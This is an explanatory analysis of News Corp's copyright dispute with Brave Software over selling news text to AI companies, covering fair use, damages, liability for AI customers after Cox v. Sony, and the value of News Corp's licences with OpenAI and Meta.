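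News Corp called this a straw man. It said it had never objected to lawful search, by which it means a search engine that lets publishers block it and shows about 50 words with a link. It limited its counterclaims to the API. But its 2025 letter had objected to the index itself and to the summaries that Brave shows ordinary users. News Corp also asked the court in its counterclaims to order the destruction of any index that contains its articles, and Brave's search engine and API use the same index. Brave could have complied by deleting only News Corp's pages, so the threat to search engines in general was overstated. Still, that would have left Brave's users unable to find the Journal, which goes well beyond stopping the sale of long passages.

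Brave also accused News Corp of copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use a copyright to control things it does not cover. A court that accepts this defence will not enforce the copyright until the misuse stops. Brave objected that News Corp was demanding money for fair use, and for "News Corp content" in general, including facts and other material that copyright does not protect.

Brave's argument about fair use adds little, because Brave wins anyway if its copying was fair use, and News Corp was entitled to ask for money if it wasn't. The argument about unprotected material is stronger, but it rests on the wording of a demand letter, which is an opening position in a negotiation. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal judges in California, noted in *Apple v. Psystar* (2011) that it had applied the copyright misuse doctrine sparingly.

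Brave had a stronger case on contracts. News Corp said in the letter that Brave had broken its websites' terms of service, which forbid scraping. Brave replied that it had never agreed to the terms, and that the Copyright Act overrides a contract claim that is really a copyright claim. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided the Anthropic case, used similar reasoning to dismiss claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that scraped it. Once Brave had read the letter, it could no longer say that it didn't know about the terms, but by then it seems to have stopped crawling the sites. News Corp's subsidiaries made only two counterclaims, both under copyright law rather than contract law, one for copying articles into the index and one for supplying the text to customers.

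### Fair use and the search API

A court can find the same copying fair for one purpose and unfair for another. Brave copied each article once and used the copy both to help people find the article and to sell passages from it. News Corp accepted a version of the first use but objected to the second.

Under the first factor, the purpose of the use, Brave said its use was transformative because News Corp offers no search engine or search API. The Ninth Circuit has favored search engines, holding in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) that Google could probably show small copies of a company's photographs in its image search because they pointed users to the pages where the photographs appeared. Brave's ordinary snippets do much the same, but a passage that Brave sends to a chatbot leads a reader to the Journal only if the chatbot shows the link and the reader follows it.

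The service in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), decided by the federal court in Manhattan, looks more like Brave's API. Meltwater scraped news sites and sent its business customers headlines, up to 300 characters from the start of each article, and a short extract around the search term. Like Brave, it compared itself to a search engine. The judge rejected its fair use defence, partly because customers clicked through to the articles less than 0.1% of the time. Brave also limits each snippet to 300 characters, and it can send five of them.

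Meltwater's customers read the extracts as they were, while AI companies use the extracts they get from Brave to write something new. Brave could point to this difference in its defence, but it could have trouble relying on what its customers write, because Brave supplies the text unchanged except in its summaries.

In a May 2025 report on AI training, the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, said RAG is less likely to be transformative when it produces summaries or shortened versions of works such as news articles than when it provides links. The office's views do not bind judges, who have disagreed about when a reworded summary infringes copyright. Before the November 2025 ruling that let publishers pursue Cohere over its summaries, another Manhattan judge, Sidney Stein, had dismissed similar claims by the Center for Investigative Reporting, according to a comment quoted by Copyhype.

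The second factor, the nature of the work, favours Brave because news articles are factual and already published. News Corp tried to weaken this point by describing the craft of journalism at length, including how a reporter words an opening paragraph to convey the right degree of doubt. This helps show that the sentences are original, but Brave could still argue that its customers want the facts in them.

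The third factor, the amount copied, depends on the disputed word counts. A customer could receive a quarter of a 1,000-word article if Brave's figures are right, or nearly all of it if News Corp's are. The choice of passages also matters. Brave's software selects the text that best answers the question, which may be the part a reader would have paid for. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's memoirs, because those words were the heart of the book. The memoirs had not yet been published, so the case is only a partial guide to articles already on the web.

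### Licences as proof of market harm

On the fourth factor, market harm, News Corp could argue that it was losing licence fees, whether or not it was losing readers. OpenAI and Meta pay for its journalism, and other publishers have similar agreements: the Financial Times with OpenAI, Reuters with Meta and the Associated Press with Google. These deals show that a licensing market exists, and an AI company that gets the text from Brave has less reason to buy a licence from News Corp.

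The usual objection to counting a lost fee as harm is that the reasoning is circular. News Corp was entitled to a fee only if Brave's copying is not fair use, because neither Brave nor its customers need permission for fair use. A judge who counts the fee as harm therefore seems to have to assume that the copying is not fair use, which is the question the harm is supposed to help decide. If this reasoning were allowed, any copyright owner could defeat any fair use defence by saying that it would have charged for the use.

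Courts have tried to solve this problem since at least *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the oil company Texaco had photocopied journal articles for its scientists. The Second Circuit acknowledged the problem and counted only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers had already set up a clearing house that sold photocopying licences, so Texaco's unpaid copying counted as harm.

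Each side could have cited a Ninth Circuit ruling. In *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), a website had published a photographer's pictures of a temporary lake in Death Valley without paying, although he had licensed them to other websites. The court held that such copying, if widespread, would destroy his licensing market. But in *Perfect 10*, the owner of the photographs also sold small versions for mobile phones, and Google still won. The owner had no evidence that anyone had used Google's thumbnails instead of buying one.

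Trial judges have split over whether lost licence fees for AI training count as harm to copyright owners. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count them in cases about language models, while Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data in Thomson Reuters's case against Ross. The Copyright Office came closer to News Corp's position in its 2025 report, which concluded that unlicensed use should weigh against an AI developer where licences for the works it needs are available or likely to become available. Where licensing isn't practical, the Office thought there would be no licensing market to harm.

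Brave Software's best reply was that it sells a different product, because News Corp may license articles for training models but cannot offer a chatbot instant search across the whole web. Brave is right about search, since an AI company with licences from News Corp and fifty other publishers would still need an index for everything else. But the distinction between training and search is weak, because OpenAI's licence also covers the use of News Corp's journalism in ChatGPT's answers. Brave's premium customers could also buy the right to store Brave's data for training, which is closer to what Brave said News Corp sells.

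News Corp would still have had to show that AI companies are paying for the kind of use that Brave supplies. A licence can also include access to archives, a clean and fast feed of new articles, the right to display a newspaper's name, and protection from a lawsuit. If a large part of the fee pays for that protection, the licence is weaker evidence of what the text is worth. Thomson has made it harder to tell how much of the fee does so by offering discounts to AI companies that come forward and threatening penalties for those that resist. Suing companies that do not pay also helps to create the licensing market that a publisher later cites in court.

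The market is still real, since the threat of a lawsuit backs every copyright licence. But the two contracts alone prove less than News Corp suggested when it said they defeat any argument that there is no harm. Better evidence would be an AI company that broke off talks with News Corp because it could get the articles from Brave. News Corp named three AI companies among Brave's customers but no lost deal, and Meta signed its licence in March 2026, when Brave's API was growing fast.

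### Counting issues or articles

As in the Perplexity case, the possible damages depended heavily on whether a court would count each article or each whole issue of the newspaper as one "work".

Suppose that Brave copied every article The Wall Street Journal published between the API's launch in May 2023 and March 2025, and that the paper published 550 issues of 100 articles each in that time. The table applies the statutory amounts of $750, $30,000 and $150,000 per work.

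| Unit | Works | Minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if wilful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | 550 | $412,500 | $16.5 million | $82.5 million |
| Article | 55,000 | $41.25 million | $1.65 billion | $8.25 billion |

If a court counted damages by issue, Brave could pay even the highest award out of one year's reported revenue. If it counted by article, the lowest award would take about five months' revenue, and the ordinary maximum would bankrupt the company. This explains why Brave feared a claim for billions of dollars.

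The Ninth Circuit asks whether each part of a larger work has economic value of its own. In *Columbia Pictures v. Krypton* (1997), it counted every episode of a television series as a separate work. An article that attracts its own readers and advertisements would probably pass that test. The Second Circuit, whose rulings apply to the Perplexity case, looks mainly at whether the owner issued the parts separately, and it counted a music album as one work in *Bryant v. Media Right* (2010). By suing in California, Brave may have chosen a court whose law favours it more on search engines but less on damages. Brave's complaint also described each article as an individual "work", although it was summarising News Corp's allegations.

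The method of counting affects negotiations as well as trials. Suppose Brave offered publishers a fifth of its $100 million revenue and News Corp's articles made up 1% of the results. News Corp's share would be $200,000 a year. It could win as much in court, at the statutory minimum, by proving that Brave had infringed 267 articles. A publisher that expects a court to count by article has little reason to accept a fee based on what its text earns for Brave. The talks in 2025 and 2026 may have failed over such a gap.

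### The dismissal and the new lawsuits

On 2 December 2026, the two sides filed an agreement to dismiss all claims and counterclaims "with prejudice", so neither can bring them again. *ニューズ・コープとBrave、AI向け記事収集めぐる著作権訴訟を取り下げ* (久遠, 2026), published by the Japanese trade site Media Innovation, reports that the court closed the case the next day. There is no public information on whether Brave paid anything, took a licence or agreed to leave News Corp's articles out of its API. If Brave copies the articles again, News Corp could normally make a new claim, unless the agreement allows the copying.

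Both companies had reasons to avoid a judgment. If News Corp had lost, Perplexity and any AI company negotiating with News Corp could have argued for paying less. Brave had become a defendant in two more lawsuits a month earlier, and Katz notes that it still faces similar claims from four newspapers.

The New York Times filed one of the new suits, and the publishers of the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel filed the other. Both cases are in Manhattan, where the Second Circuit's decision against TVEyes, which sold clips of television news, is binding. According to Novaknown, Brave again argues in its defence that it does what every search engine does.

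The newspapers also make claims that News Corp's subsidiaries did not. One seeks the money Brave made by replacing advertisements on the newspapers' pages, Rijo reports. In 2016, seventeen newspaper publishers, including Dow Jones, objected to Brave's plans to do this, but News Corp mentioned the episode only as background and believed Brave had given up the practice.

*New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the newspapers also allege that Brave gets around paywalls. In 2025 Brave Software told the California court that it never indexed content behind a paywall, but elsewhere in the same complaint it wrote "only behind a paywall". With the word "only", the denial might not cover subscriber articles that a publisher opens to search crawlers or that another site has republished. If Brave sold such text, the newspapers could argue that they lost subscriptions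 as well as visits.

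## Can customers of an AI data seller be sued?

News Corp may still be able to sue Brave's customers even though its case against Brave was dismissed. In August 2026 Thomson told analysts that News Corp was also focusing on clients who had "knowingly or unknowingly" bought stolen goods. Companies that settle a copyright suit often also agree not to sue the defendant's customers, but Brave and News Corp have not published their terms.

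A company that buys scraped articles can infringe copyright without knowing it. But it infringes by copying or publishing the text, not by paying for it, so the legal threat is much stronger against some customers than others, depending on what they do with the text.

### Who the customers are

News Corp alleged in its July 2026 counterclaims that Perplexity, Cohere and Mistral were customers of Brave's "Data for AI" service before 27 February 2025. Cohere, a Canadian company, and Mistral, a French one, develop language models. News Corp made the allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their client thinks is true but cannot yet prove. It said only that the three "could obtain" its articles through Brave, and did not identify any article that they had received.

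Thomson spoke of "better-known companies", which hardly describes Cohere or Mistral, so he may have had others in mind. *New York Times sues Brave over alleged content scraping* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the Times's suit lists the same three names plus Anthropic and xAI, the developer of Grok. The full list is probably longer, since Brave has said that it supplies most of the ten leading models and that some of them use no other search index. Even OpenAI and Meta could be customers. If so, they would point to their licences from News Corp, and the dispute would be about whether those licences cover text bought from somebody else.

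"Clients" could also mean businesses further down the supply chain. Thomson accused both Perplexity and Brave of taking News Corp's work. Perplexity also sells its service to companies, so a bank whose analysts use it could count as a client.

### Stolen goods and copied text

The rules on buying stolen goods do not transfer easily to copied text. For example, it is a crime to knowingly buy a stolen bicycle, and even an innocent buyer usually has to give it back because the thief did not own it.

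In the leading case, *Dowling v. United States* (1985), a collector named Paul Dowling and a business partner had pressed records of unreleased Elvis Presley performances and sold them by mail without paying the owners of the songs. Prosecutors charged Dowling with copyright infringement and with violating the National Stolen Property Act, which makes it a federal crime to move goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines knowing they were stolen. The trial court convicted him of both, but the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the stolen-property convictions by a vote of 6–3.

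The justices reasoned that the goods a defendant moves must be the same goods that somebody took. Nobody had stolen Dowling's records, which he had paid a factory to make. He had used the songs without permission, but an infringer does not take control of a copyright or wholly deprive the owner of its use. Copyright also has limits, such as fair use, that ownership of physical goods lacks. The justices worried about how far the government's theory would reach. Its lawyer had conceded that it would allow the prosecution of The Nation, which had printed 300 words of Gerald Ford's memoirs, for carrying enough copies across a state line. The Wall Street Journal is in much the same position as the owners of Presley's songs, because it still has an article and can still sell it after Brave copies it.

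Bootlegging remained illegal after *Dowling*. Dowling never appealed his nine convictions for copyright infringement, and the justices left open what would have happened if prosecutors had charged him with using stolen tapes. Copyhype's *Is Copyright Infringement Theft* (2010) argues that people misuse the case to claim that infringement is never theft, and the justices accepted in their opinion that people may loosely link the two. Thomson's phrase is fair enough as rhetoric, but it does not describe a legal claim he could bring.

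Prosecutors later tried to get around *Dowling* by charging a student, David LaMacchia, with wire fraud over an online bulletin board where people copied software for free. They alleged losses of more than $1 million and argued that *Dowling* was only about physical taking, according to Digital Law Online's *U.S. v. LaMacchia*. The judge dismissed the charge in 1994. Three years later, Congress made such conduct a crime through the No Electronic Theft Act, which amended copyright law but not the law of stolen property.

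State law is not much more promising for a plaintiff. In California, the victim of a theft can sue anyone who knowingly received the stolen property and recover three times the loss. But the Copyright Act overrides state claims that amount to copyright claims, and a customer who bought "unknowingly" would not be liable under the California law.

Copyright owners also have no right to stop people from possessing or reading a copy, so someone who buys and reads a pirated paperback doesn't infringe. But a computer that receives digital text usually makes a new copy, which may infringe. In the 2001 Napster case, the Ninth Circuit treated people who downloaded songs as infringers, and an AI company that saves Brave's response on its server is doing something similar. A copy that lasts only a moment may not count. In the Cablevision case, the Second Circuit disregarded data that stayed in a buffer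 for no more than 1.2 seconds.

### Liability without knowledge

A company that copies a protected work without permission is liable for direct infringement whatever it knew or intended, unless it has a defence such as fair use. Thomson is therefore right that a customer can infringe "unknowingly" if it does its own copying.

The customer's knowledge does affect the damages. For 1,000 articles, statutory damages could be as low as $200,000 if the customer had no reason to suspect infringement, or as high as $150 million if it infringed wilfully.

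An AI company might struggle to qualify for the reduced damages. A copyright notice on the published work generally rules them out for anyone who had access to it. In *Maverick v. Harper* (2010), the Fifth Circuit applied this rule to a woman who had downloaded songs as a teenager. The files carried no notice, but the court ruled against her because the CDs sold in shops did. News sites print a notice on their pages, so the rule may also apply to a customer that received only the text from Brave, without the notice.

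### What *Cox v. Sony* changed

News Corp could also argue that a customer is secondarily liable for copying by Brave or by the customer's own users. Until 2026, appeals courts generally held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to operators of computer systems who knew of specific infringing material and could have taken "simple measures" against it. Under that test, News Corp could have sent an AI company a list of News Corp websites and argued that filtering them out of Brave's results was a simple measure.

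The Supreme Court rejected this approach on 25 March 2026, in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices accusing its subscribers of sharing music. In two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

All nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways:

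- The provider induced the infringement, for instance by advertising the service as a way to infringe.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use.

Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that Cox was not liable but would have left room for other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting. The copyright scholar Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, criticises the majority for dropping a standard without discussing the decisions of the appeals courts that had used it for over 50 years.

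The law firm Knobbe Martens says *Cox* may affect generative AI services. A chatbot has many lawful uses, so its developer would not be liable merely for knowing that some users get it to reproduce articles. But a publisher would claim direct infringement, arguing that the developer's own system made the copy, and *Cox* is no defense to that claim.

Holding a customer responsible for Brave's copying would be even harder. In the Supreme Court's main cases on secondary liability, copyright owners sued a supplier over what its customers did. The suppliers provided a film of *Ben-Hur* (1911), Sony's video recorders (1984), Grokster's free file-sharing software (2005) and Cox's internet connections. News Corp would instead have to hold a customer liable for what its supplier did. An AI company that pays for a search service used by thousands of others has not obviously induced the copying. News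 Corp would have a better case against a company that had asked Brave to fetch the Journal's subscriber-only articles.

*Cox* did not address vicarious liability, another kind of secondary liability. It applies to a company that can supervise the infringement and profits directly from it. An AI company chooses its queries but has no obvious way to control where Brave's crawlers go. Direct profit is also difficult to prove. A lower court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same flat fee whether they infringed or not. AI companies could make the same argument about their own subscribers, although fresh news may be one reason people subscribe.

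### One article and three customers

Because secondary liability is now so hard to prove, News Corp's best claims would concern what customers did themselves. Suppose the Journal reports a takeover in a 1,000-word article, and Brave copies it into its index. A news app buys a 250-word passage from Brave and shows it to its users. An AI developer buys the same passage, stores it and trains a model on it. A consultancy's staff only read Brave's AI summary of the article.

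| Customer | Right engaged | What knowledge changes | Best argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| News app | Reproduction and public display | Damages | The passage helps people find the article |
| AI developer | Reproduction, in storage and again in training | Damages, and perhaps the fair use analysis | Training is transformative |
| Consultancy | Probably none | Nothing, if staff only read | It has no need of fair use unless staff copy the summary |

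The app has the weakest position. Its argument works for a sentence and a link, as in Google's search results, but a quarter of the article may satisfy the reader. Meltwater, which sent its clients headlines and extracts from news stories, lost its case over much shorter passages.

The app also cannot simply rely on Brave's defence, because courts assess each user's purpose separately. In 1996 the Sixth Circuit held that a commercial copy shop could not rely on the fair use rights of the students who bought its course packs. Separate assessment can also help a customer, because an app that showed one sentence from Brave's index might not have infringed even if Brave did by building it.

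The developer can cite Judges Alsup and Chhabria, who both accepted that training a language model is transformative. Storing the copied text is riskier, because Alsup ruled against Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books, and News Corp could compare Brave's index to that library. The comparison is imperfect, because Brave has a serious fair use argument for copying web pages into a search index, while LibGen has no comparable argument for giving away whole books. A judge who thinks like Alsup might still be harder on a developer that knew its supplier disguised its crawlers, though the Supreme Court has doubted that bad faith matters to fair use.

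Ross lost to Thomson Reuters even though it got its training data from a contractor, so a buyer can lose such a case. But Ross had commissioned that data to build a competitor to Westlaw, which is quite different from buying general search results in bulk.

The consultancy faces little legal risk. If the summary gives only the facts of the takeover, copyright does not protect them. If it repeats the Journal's sentences, Brave made that copy, and an employee who reads it is not displaying it to the public. This is true even if the employee knows exactly where the text came from, which is the main difference between copyright and the law of stolen goods. The risk grows if staff save such summaries in a shared library or email them to 500 colleagues. Texaco lost its case over photocopies it made for its own scientists. Still, most businesses that only use AI tools probably face as little risk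 as the consultancy.

### What a warning letter would do

A customer that received a letter from News Corp identifying its articles would find it very hard to claim afterwards that it had no reason to suspect infringement. If the customer kept copying, News Corp could argue that the copying was wilful. The customer could answer that it honestly believed its use was fair, which is a reasonable belief while judges still disagree about whether such use is fair.

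However, a letter does not change what a customer knew before receiving it. If an app showed Journal passages in 2024, a court would ask what the app's owner knew then. Since Brave seems to have stopped crawling News Corp's sites in March 2025, a letter now would matter mainly to customers that still store the text and plan to train new models on it.

A letter would be even weaker evidence of contributory infringement, since Cox was not liable despite receiving 163,000 notices. Ochoa also infers from the decision that contributory infringers do not act wilfully merely because they know about another person's infringement, although the justices did not address that question directly.

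Thomson's remarks on the call are a poor substitute for a letter because he named no customer and no article. His vagueness may still help News Corp. A company that has been specifically accused can ask a court of its own choosing for a declaratory judgment, as Brave did, but this would be harder for one that only suspects Thomson meant it.

News Corp also has only three years to bring a claim under the Copyright Act. Brave's API delivered its articles from about May 2023 to March 2025, so three years had already passed since the earliest deliveries when Thomson spoke. Many courts count the three years from when the owner discovered the infringement, or should have, so News Corp might still be able to sue over those deliveries.

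### Storage rights and indemnities

The "storage rights" that Brave sold to its premium customers would not be a defence against News Corp, because nobody can license a copyright that belongs to someone else. They might help a customer show that it acted in good faith. That argument is weaker if the customer knew Brave had publicly said it was not selling rights to the content itself, because a careful buyer would have understood that Brave did not have the newspapers' permission.

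The rights could cause more legal trouble for Brave itself. Under *Cox*, a copyright owner must show that a supplier encouraged infringement. A supplier that advertises the right to store text for training is openly encouraging people to copy it. Whether this counts as inducement depends on whether the customers' copying is fair use.

Some customers also have an indemnity, a supplier's promise to pay if someone sues them. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all offered business customers some protection against copyright claims over their AI products' output. News Corp can still sue a customer who has an indemnity, but the cost moves to the supplier, if the supplier can pay it. Brave's reported revenue is about $100 million a year, so an indemnity from Brave would be worth little against a claim for billions.

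Indemnities have exceptions too. OpenAI's terms, for example, have excluded output that the customer knew or should have known was infringing. Thomson used similar words, probably for effect, when he warned on News Corp's August call that buyers "should know" what they possess. A letter giving a customer the same warning about particular articles might give its supplier grounds to refuse to pay. For a business that relies on an indemnity, losing it could be the most expensive consequence of a warning.

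### Who has sued a customer so far

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports that News Corp had sued or sent a demand to any company for buying text from Brave. Its subsidiaries are suing Perplexity, one of the alleged customers, but they filed that case almost two years before Thomson's threat, and News Corp describes it as a case about "Perplexity's own infringement". In the Brave case, News Corp asked the court to stop Brave from using any database that contained News Corp articles, including third parties' databases, but it did not ask for an order against the third parties themselves.

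The New York Times and the three other newspapers are suing Brave but have not sued its customers so far either. Their complaints name Anthropic, Perplexity and xAI, but not as defendants, according to Radar Digital's *New York Times sues Brave over content used in AI* (2026). Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the newspapers call Brave a "dealer" in scraped news.

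Reddit went further in October 2025, when it sued Perplexity and three companies that it accuses of scraping Reddit posts from Google's search results. It alleges that Perplexity was a customer of at least one of them. Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, so Reddit relies mainly on a separate part of copyright law, which forbids bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. News Corp made no such claim against Brave, but newspapers that accuse a data seller of bypassing their paywalls might.

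News Corp has a commercial reason not to sue the customers, since the "better-known companies" are also the ones most able to pay for a licence. It may also lack the evidence to win damages from a customer, because it would have to show which articles that customer received and what it did with them. Brave's records might have shown which articles each customer received, but News Corp dropped its case less than five months after making its counterclaims. The four newspapers can still ask for those records in their own suits. If Brave kept them and a judge orders it to hand them over, the records could show which AI companies received the newspapers' articles.

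## The licences with OpenAI and Meta

News Corp would rather sell the better-known AI companies a licence than sue them, and OpenAI and Meta have both bought one. Thomson presents both companies as an example to the rest of the industry. He has disclosed very little about what they pay, or about whether News Corp loses readers when an AI product can use its articles to answer questions.

### What OpenAI and Meta bought

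News Corp and OpenAI announced their agreement on 22 May 2024. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), OpenAI gets current and archived articles from the main news titles, including The Wall Street Journal, Barron's, MarketWatch, the New York Post, The Times, The Sun and The Australian. It may display this content in response to users' questions and use it "to enhance its products". The licence does not cover content from News Corp's other businesses, such as HarperCollins's books or the property listings.

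"Enhance" is vague, but it is probably broad enough to include training. When the licence runs out, OpenAI would need a new agreement, or a good fair use argument, to keep displaying new Journal articles in its answers, but a model already trained on the archive would retain what it learned. If other courts follow Judge Alsup and treat training on lawfully acquired text as fair use, the right to train will also be worth less at renewal, and News Corp will mainly be selling access to new articles.

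The Wall Street Journal reported at the time that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, in cash and in credits for OpenAI's technology. That averages $50 million a year, and the agreement would run until 2029. Credits are worth less than cash unless News Corp would have bought the technology anyway. If a fifth of the payment came as credits that News Corp couldn't use, the deal would really be worth $40 million a year.

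The Meta agreement followed in March 2026. Tobitt reports that it is worth up to $50 million a year and lets Meta use News Corp's content in its AI products. Meta may pay less than that, for instance if the fee depends on how much content it uses, as in Amazon's deal with Reach, the British publisher of the Mirror and the Express. Thomson told analysts in August that the Meta deal was contributing at both Dow Jones and the newspapers, so the licence presumably covers titles in both divisions.

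Thomson treats most of the other terms as confidential and has not said how much of the income is guaranteed. OpenAI made no public promise about links or traffic when it announced its deal. But Thomson insists that the agreements are "not merely transactional", and News Corp promised to share journalistic expertise with OpenAI as well as text.

### What the licences earn

The table compares the reported sums with News Corp's fiscal 2026 revenue of $9,028 million and Total Segment EBITDA of $1,627 million. It assumes that OpenAI pays the same amount every year, that Meta pays the maximum, and that the licences cost almost nothing to fulfil.

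| Licences counted | Annual income | Share of revenue | Share of EBITDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI only | $50 million | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| OpenAI, and Meta for four months | $67 million | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| OpenAI and Meta for a full year | $100 million | 1.1% | 6.1% |

The middle row is closest to what News Corp could have earned in fiscal 2026, because Meta signed about four months before the year ended. The last row shows what a full year of both licences would add to a company of the same size.

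Licence income looks small compared with revenue but makes a more substantial contribution to profit, because News Corp has already paid for the journalism. It matters most to the news businesses, Dow Jones and News Media, which together made $802 million in EBITDA. Licence income of $100 million would be about an eighth of that.

The assumption of near-zero cost is fair for the sale itself, since sending OpenAI an article the Journal has already published costs very little. But it leaves out the lawsuits that are supposed to encourage other companies to sign, and any readers News Corp loses.

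News Corp's accounts don't give enough detail to check these estimates directly. The company credits content licensing for some of the growth at Dow Jones and News Media, but that can include ordinary syndication to other publishers and databases. On the August call, Chandrashekar, the chief financial officer, said the company had "added new AI licensing revenues" in fiscal 2026, without giving an amount.

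The figures for April to June 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much content licensing added to growth at Dow Jones. Its circulation and subscription revenue grew by $35 million, or 7%, from about $500 million a year earlier. Within that total, professional information products grew 5% and circulation grew 3%. Growth of 5% across the whole $500 million would have added $25 million, and growth of 3% would have added $15 million. So about $10 million to $20 million must have come from something else, and content licensing is the only other cause that News Corp names.

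Meta's reported maximum works out at $12.5 million a quarter, so the estimate roughly fits a Meta deal that had just begun to pay. But rounding in the percentages could move the estimate by a few million dollars, and some of the growth may come from licences unrelated to AI. Accounting rules can also require a company to record the fee for an existing archive when it hands the archive over, which would make revenue from a deal look unusually high in the first quarter.

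The OpenAI licence accounts for little of the profit growth in News Corp's record year. The contract was already in force throughout fiscal 2025, so if its payments stayed level, they added nothing to the increase. Total Segment EBITDA rose by $212 million, of which four months of Meta's maximum fee would account for about $17 million.

Licensing has not turned the newspapers around either. News Media's advertising revenue fell by $16 million over the year, mainly because of weaker print advertising, and would have fallen by $44 million without favourable exchange rates. A year's payment from one of the AI companies would barely cover that $44 million. Chandrashekar expects the division to get "some benefit" from new licensing revenue in fiscal 2027.

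### Whether a licence costs readers

In August, Karnovsky, the JPMorgan analyst, asked Thomson why he was confident that the licences did not hurt traffic. Thomson gave no traffic data in his reply, and News Corp's published audience figures do not show whether the licences hurt traffic.

| Measure | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun, monthly users | 87 million | 65 million | −25% |
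| New York Post network, monthly users | 90 million | 77 million | −14% |
| The Times and Sunday Times, digital subscribers | 640,000 | 681,000 | +6% |
| Dow Jones news products, subscriptions (quarterly average) | 6.26 million | 6.73 million | +7% |

AI may be taking readers from free tabloids and leaving subscription papers alone, since a chatbot can replace a short celebrity story more easily than a subscription that someone uses every day at work. The table isn't enough to show this, because the titles differ in many other ways, such as how much they depend on Google and social media for visitors. The Sun counts its users with a tracking tool from Meta and the Post with one from Google, and a change in privacy settings can alter such counts even if people read just as much. News events also make single months hard to compare. For example, the men's football World Cup should have helped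 The Sun in June 2026.

The growth in subscriptions is also weak evidence that people are not giving up newspapers for ChatGPT, because News Corp attributes much of the Journal's growth to enterprise subscriptions, which employers and other organisations buy in bulk. Thomson mentioned recent deals with Delta Air Lines, which buys the Journal for its customers, and Charles Schwab. In the last quarter of the year, digital-only subscriptions at Dow Jones grew 9% while digital circulation revenue grew 6%, so the average digital subscription brought in about 3% less than a year before.

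Karnovsky's question was about the licences, and even a perfect measurement of AI's effect on traffic would not fully answer it. Suppose 100 people would visit the Post to read a story if chatbots did not exist, and 80 visit when chatbots answer from other newspapers' reports. If a licence lets ChatGPT use the Post's own story and link to it, the number could fall to 75 because the answer is better, or rise to 85 because some users follow the link. AI has reduced the Post's traffic in both cases, but the licence has reduced it only in the first.

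Refusing a licence may not protect a publisher much. Chatbots did well on questions about BBC stories while hardly ever citing the BBC. If many outlets cover a story, News Corp could turn down OpenAI's money and still lose the readers. Refusing may work better for an exclusive, because without the Journal's article ChatGPT may have no source until other outlets report the story.

A licence would have to drive away many paying readers before it lost money. Chandrashekar said the full price of a digital Journal subscription had risen from $39.99 to $44.99 for new customers, or about $540 a year. To cancel out $100 million in licence fees, News Corp would have to lose about 185,000 subscribers at that price, or 4% of the Journal's digital-only subscriptions. If the departing subscribers were paying half price, the number would be 370,000.

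### Studies of AI search and clicks

Researchers have mostly studied the AI summaries above Google's search results, which reach far more people than any licensed chatbot answer about the news. The Pew Research Center analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. When a Google results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when the page had no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits.

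Those figures suggest that summaries roughly halve clicks, but Pew observed the searches and did not assign summaries at random. Google tends to show summaries for questions with short answers, and people might not have clicked much after those searches anyway.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) dealt with that problem by comparing English Wikipedia articles, whose readers were getting Google's summaries, with articles on the same subjects in languages where Google had not yet launched them. The summaries reduced traffic to the English articles by about 15%. This is better evidence of cause, because interest in a subject such as volcanoes should rise or fall in several languages at once. But an encyclopedia is unlike a newspaper, because its readers often want a fact, while newspaper readers may want the latest developments or a columnist they like.

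Google disputes the general picture. Its head of search, Liz Reid, said in August 2025 that total clicks from search to websites had been relatively stable over the previous year, but did not publish the data. Both sides could be right if clicks have moved from newspapers to other sites, such as forums and video platforms.

Zhao and Berman came closest to Karnovsky's question, though they studied publishers that blocked AI crawlers rather than publishers that licensed their work. They compared changes in traffic at large publishers that blocked the crawlers with changes at publishers that had not, and associated blocking with a 23% fall in total traffic and a 14% fall in visits by people. If that is right, a publisher can lose readers by blocking AI companies. But publishers choose whether and when to block, and some may have changed other things at the same time. A publisher can also license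 one AI company and block the rest, as News Corp tries to do.

None of these studies measures the effect of signing a licence. OpenAI and News Corp could measure it by keeping randomly chosen Journal articles out of ChatGPT for a day and comparing their visits with those of the rest. The comparison would miss readers who cancel their subscriptions months later, but it would be better evidence than Thomson's assurance that OpenAI and Meta are "savvy distributors".

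### Large platforms and specialised firms

Thomson told Karnovsky that the deals in his pipeline were a mix of "horizontal" and "vertical". A horizontal deal is with a large digital or AI company whose product answers questions on any subject, as OpenAI's and Meta's do. A vertical deal is with a company that builds an AI product for one sector, where Thomson said News Corp's content would be "crucial".

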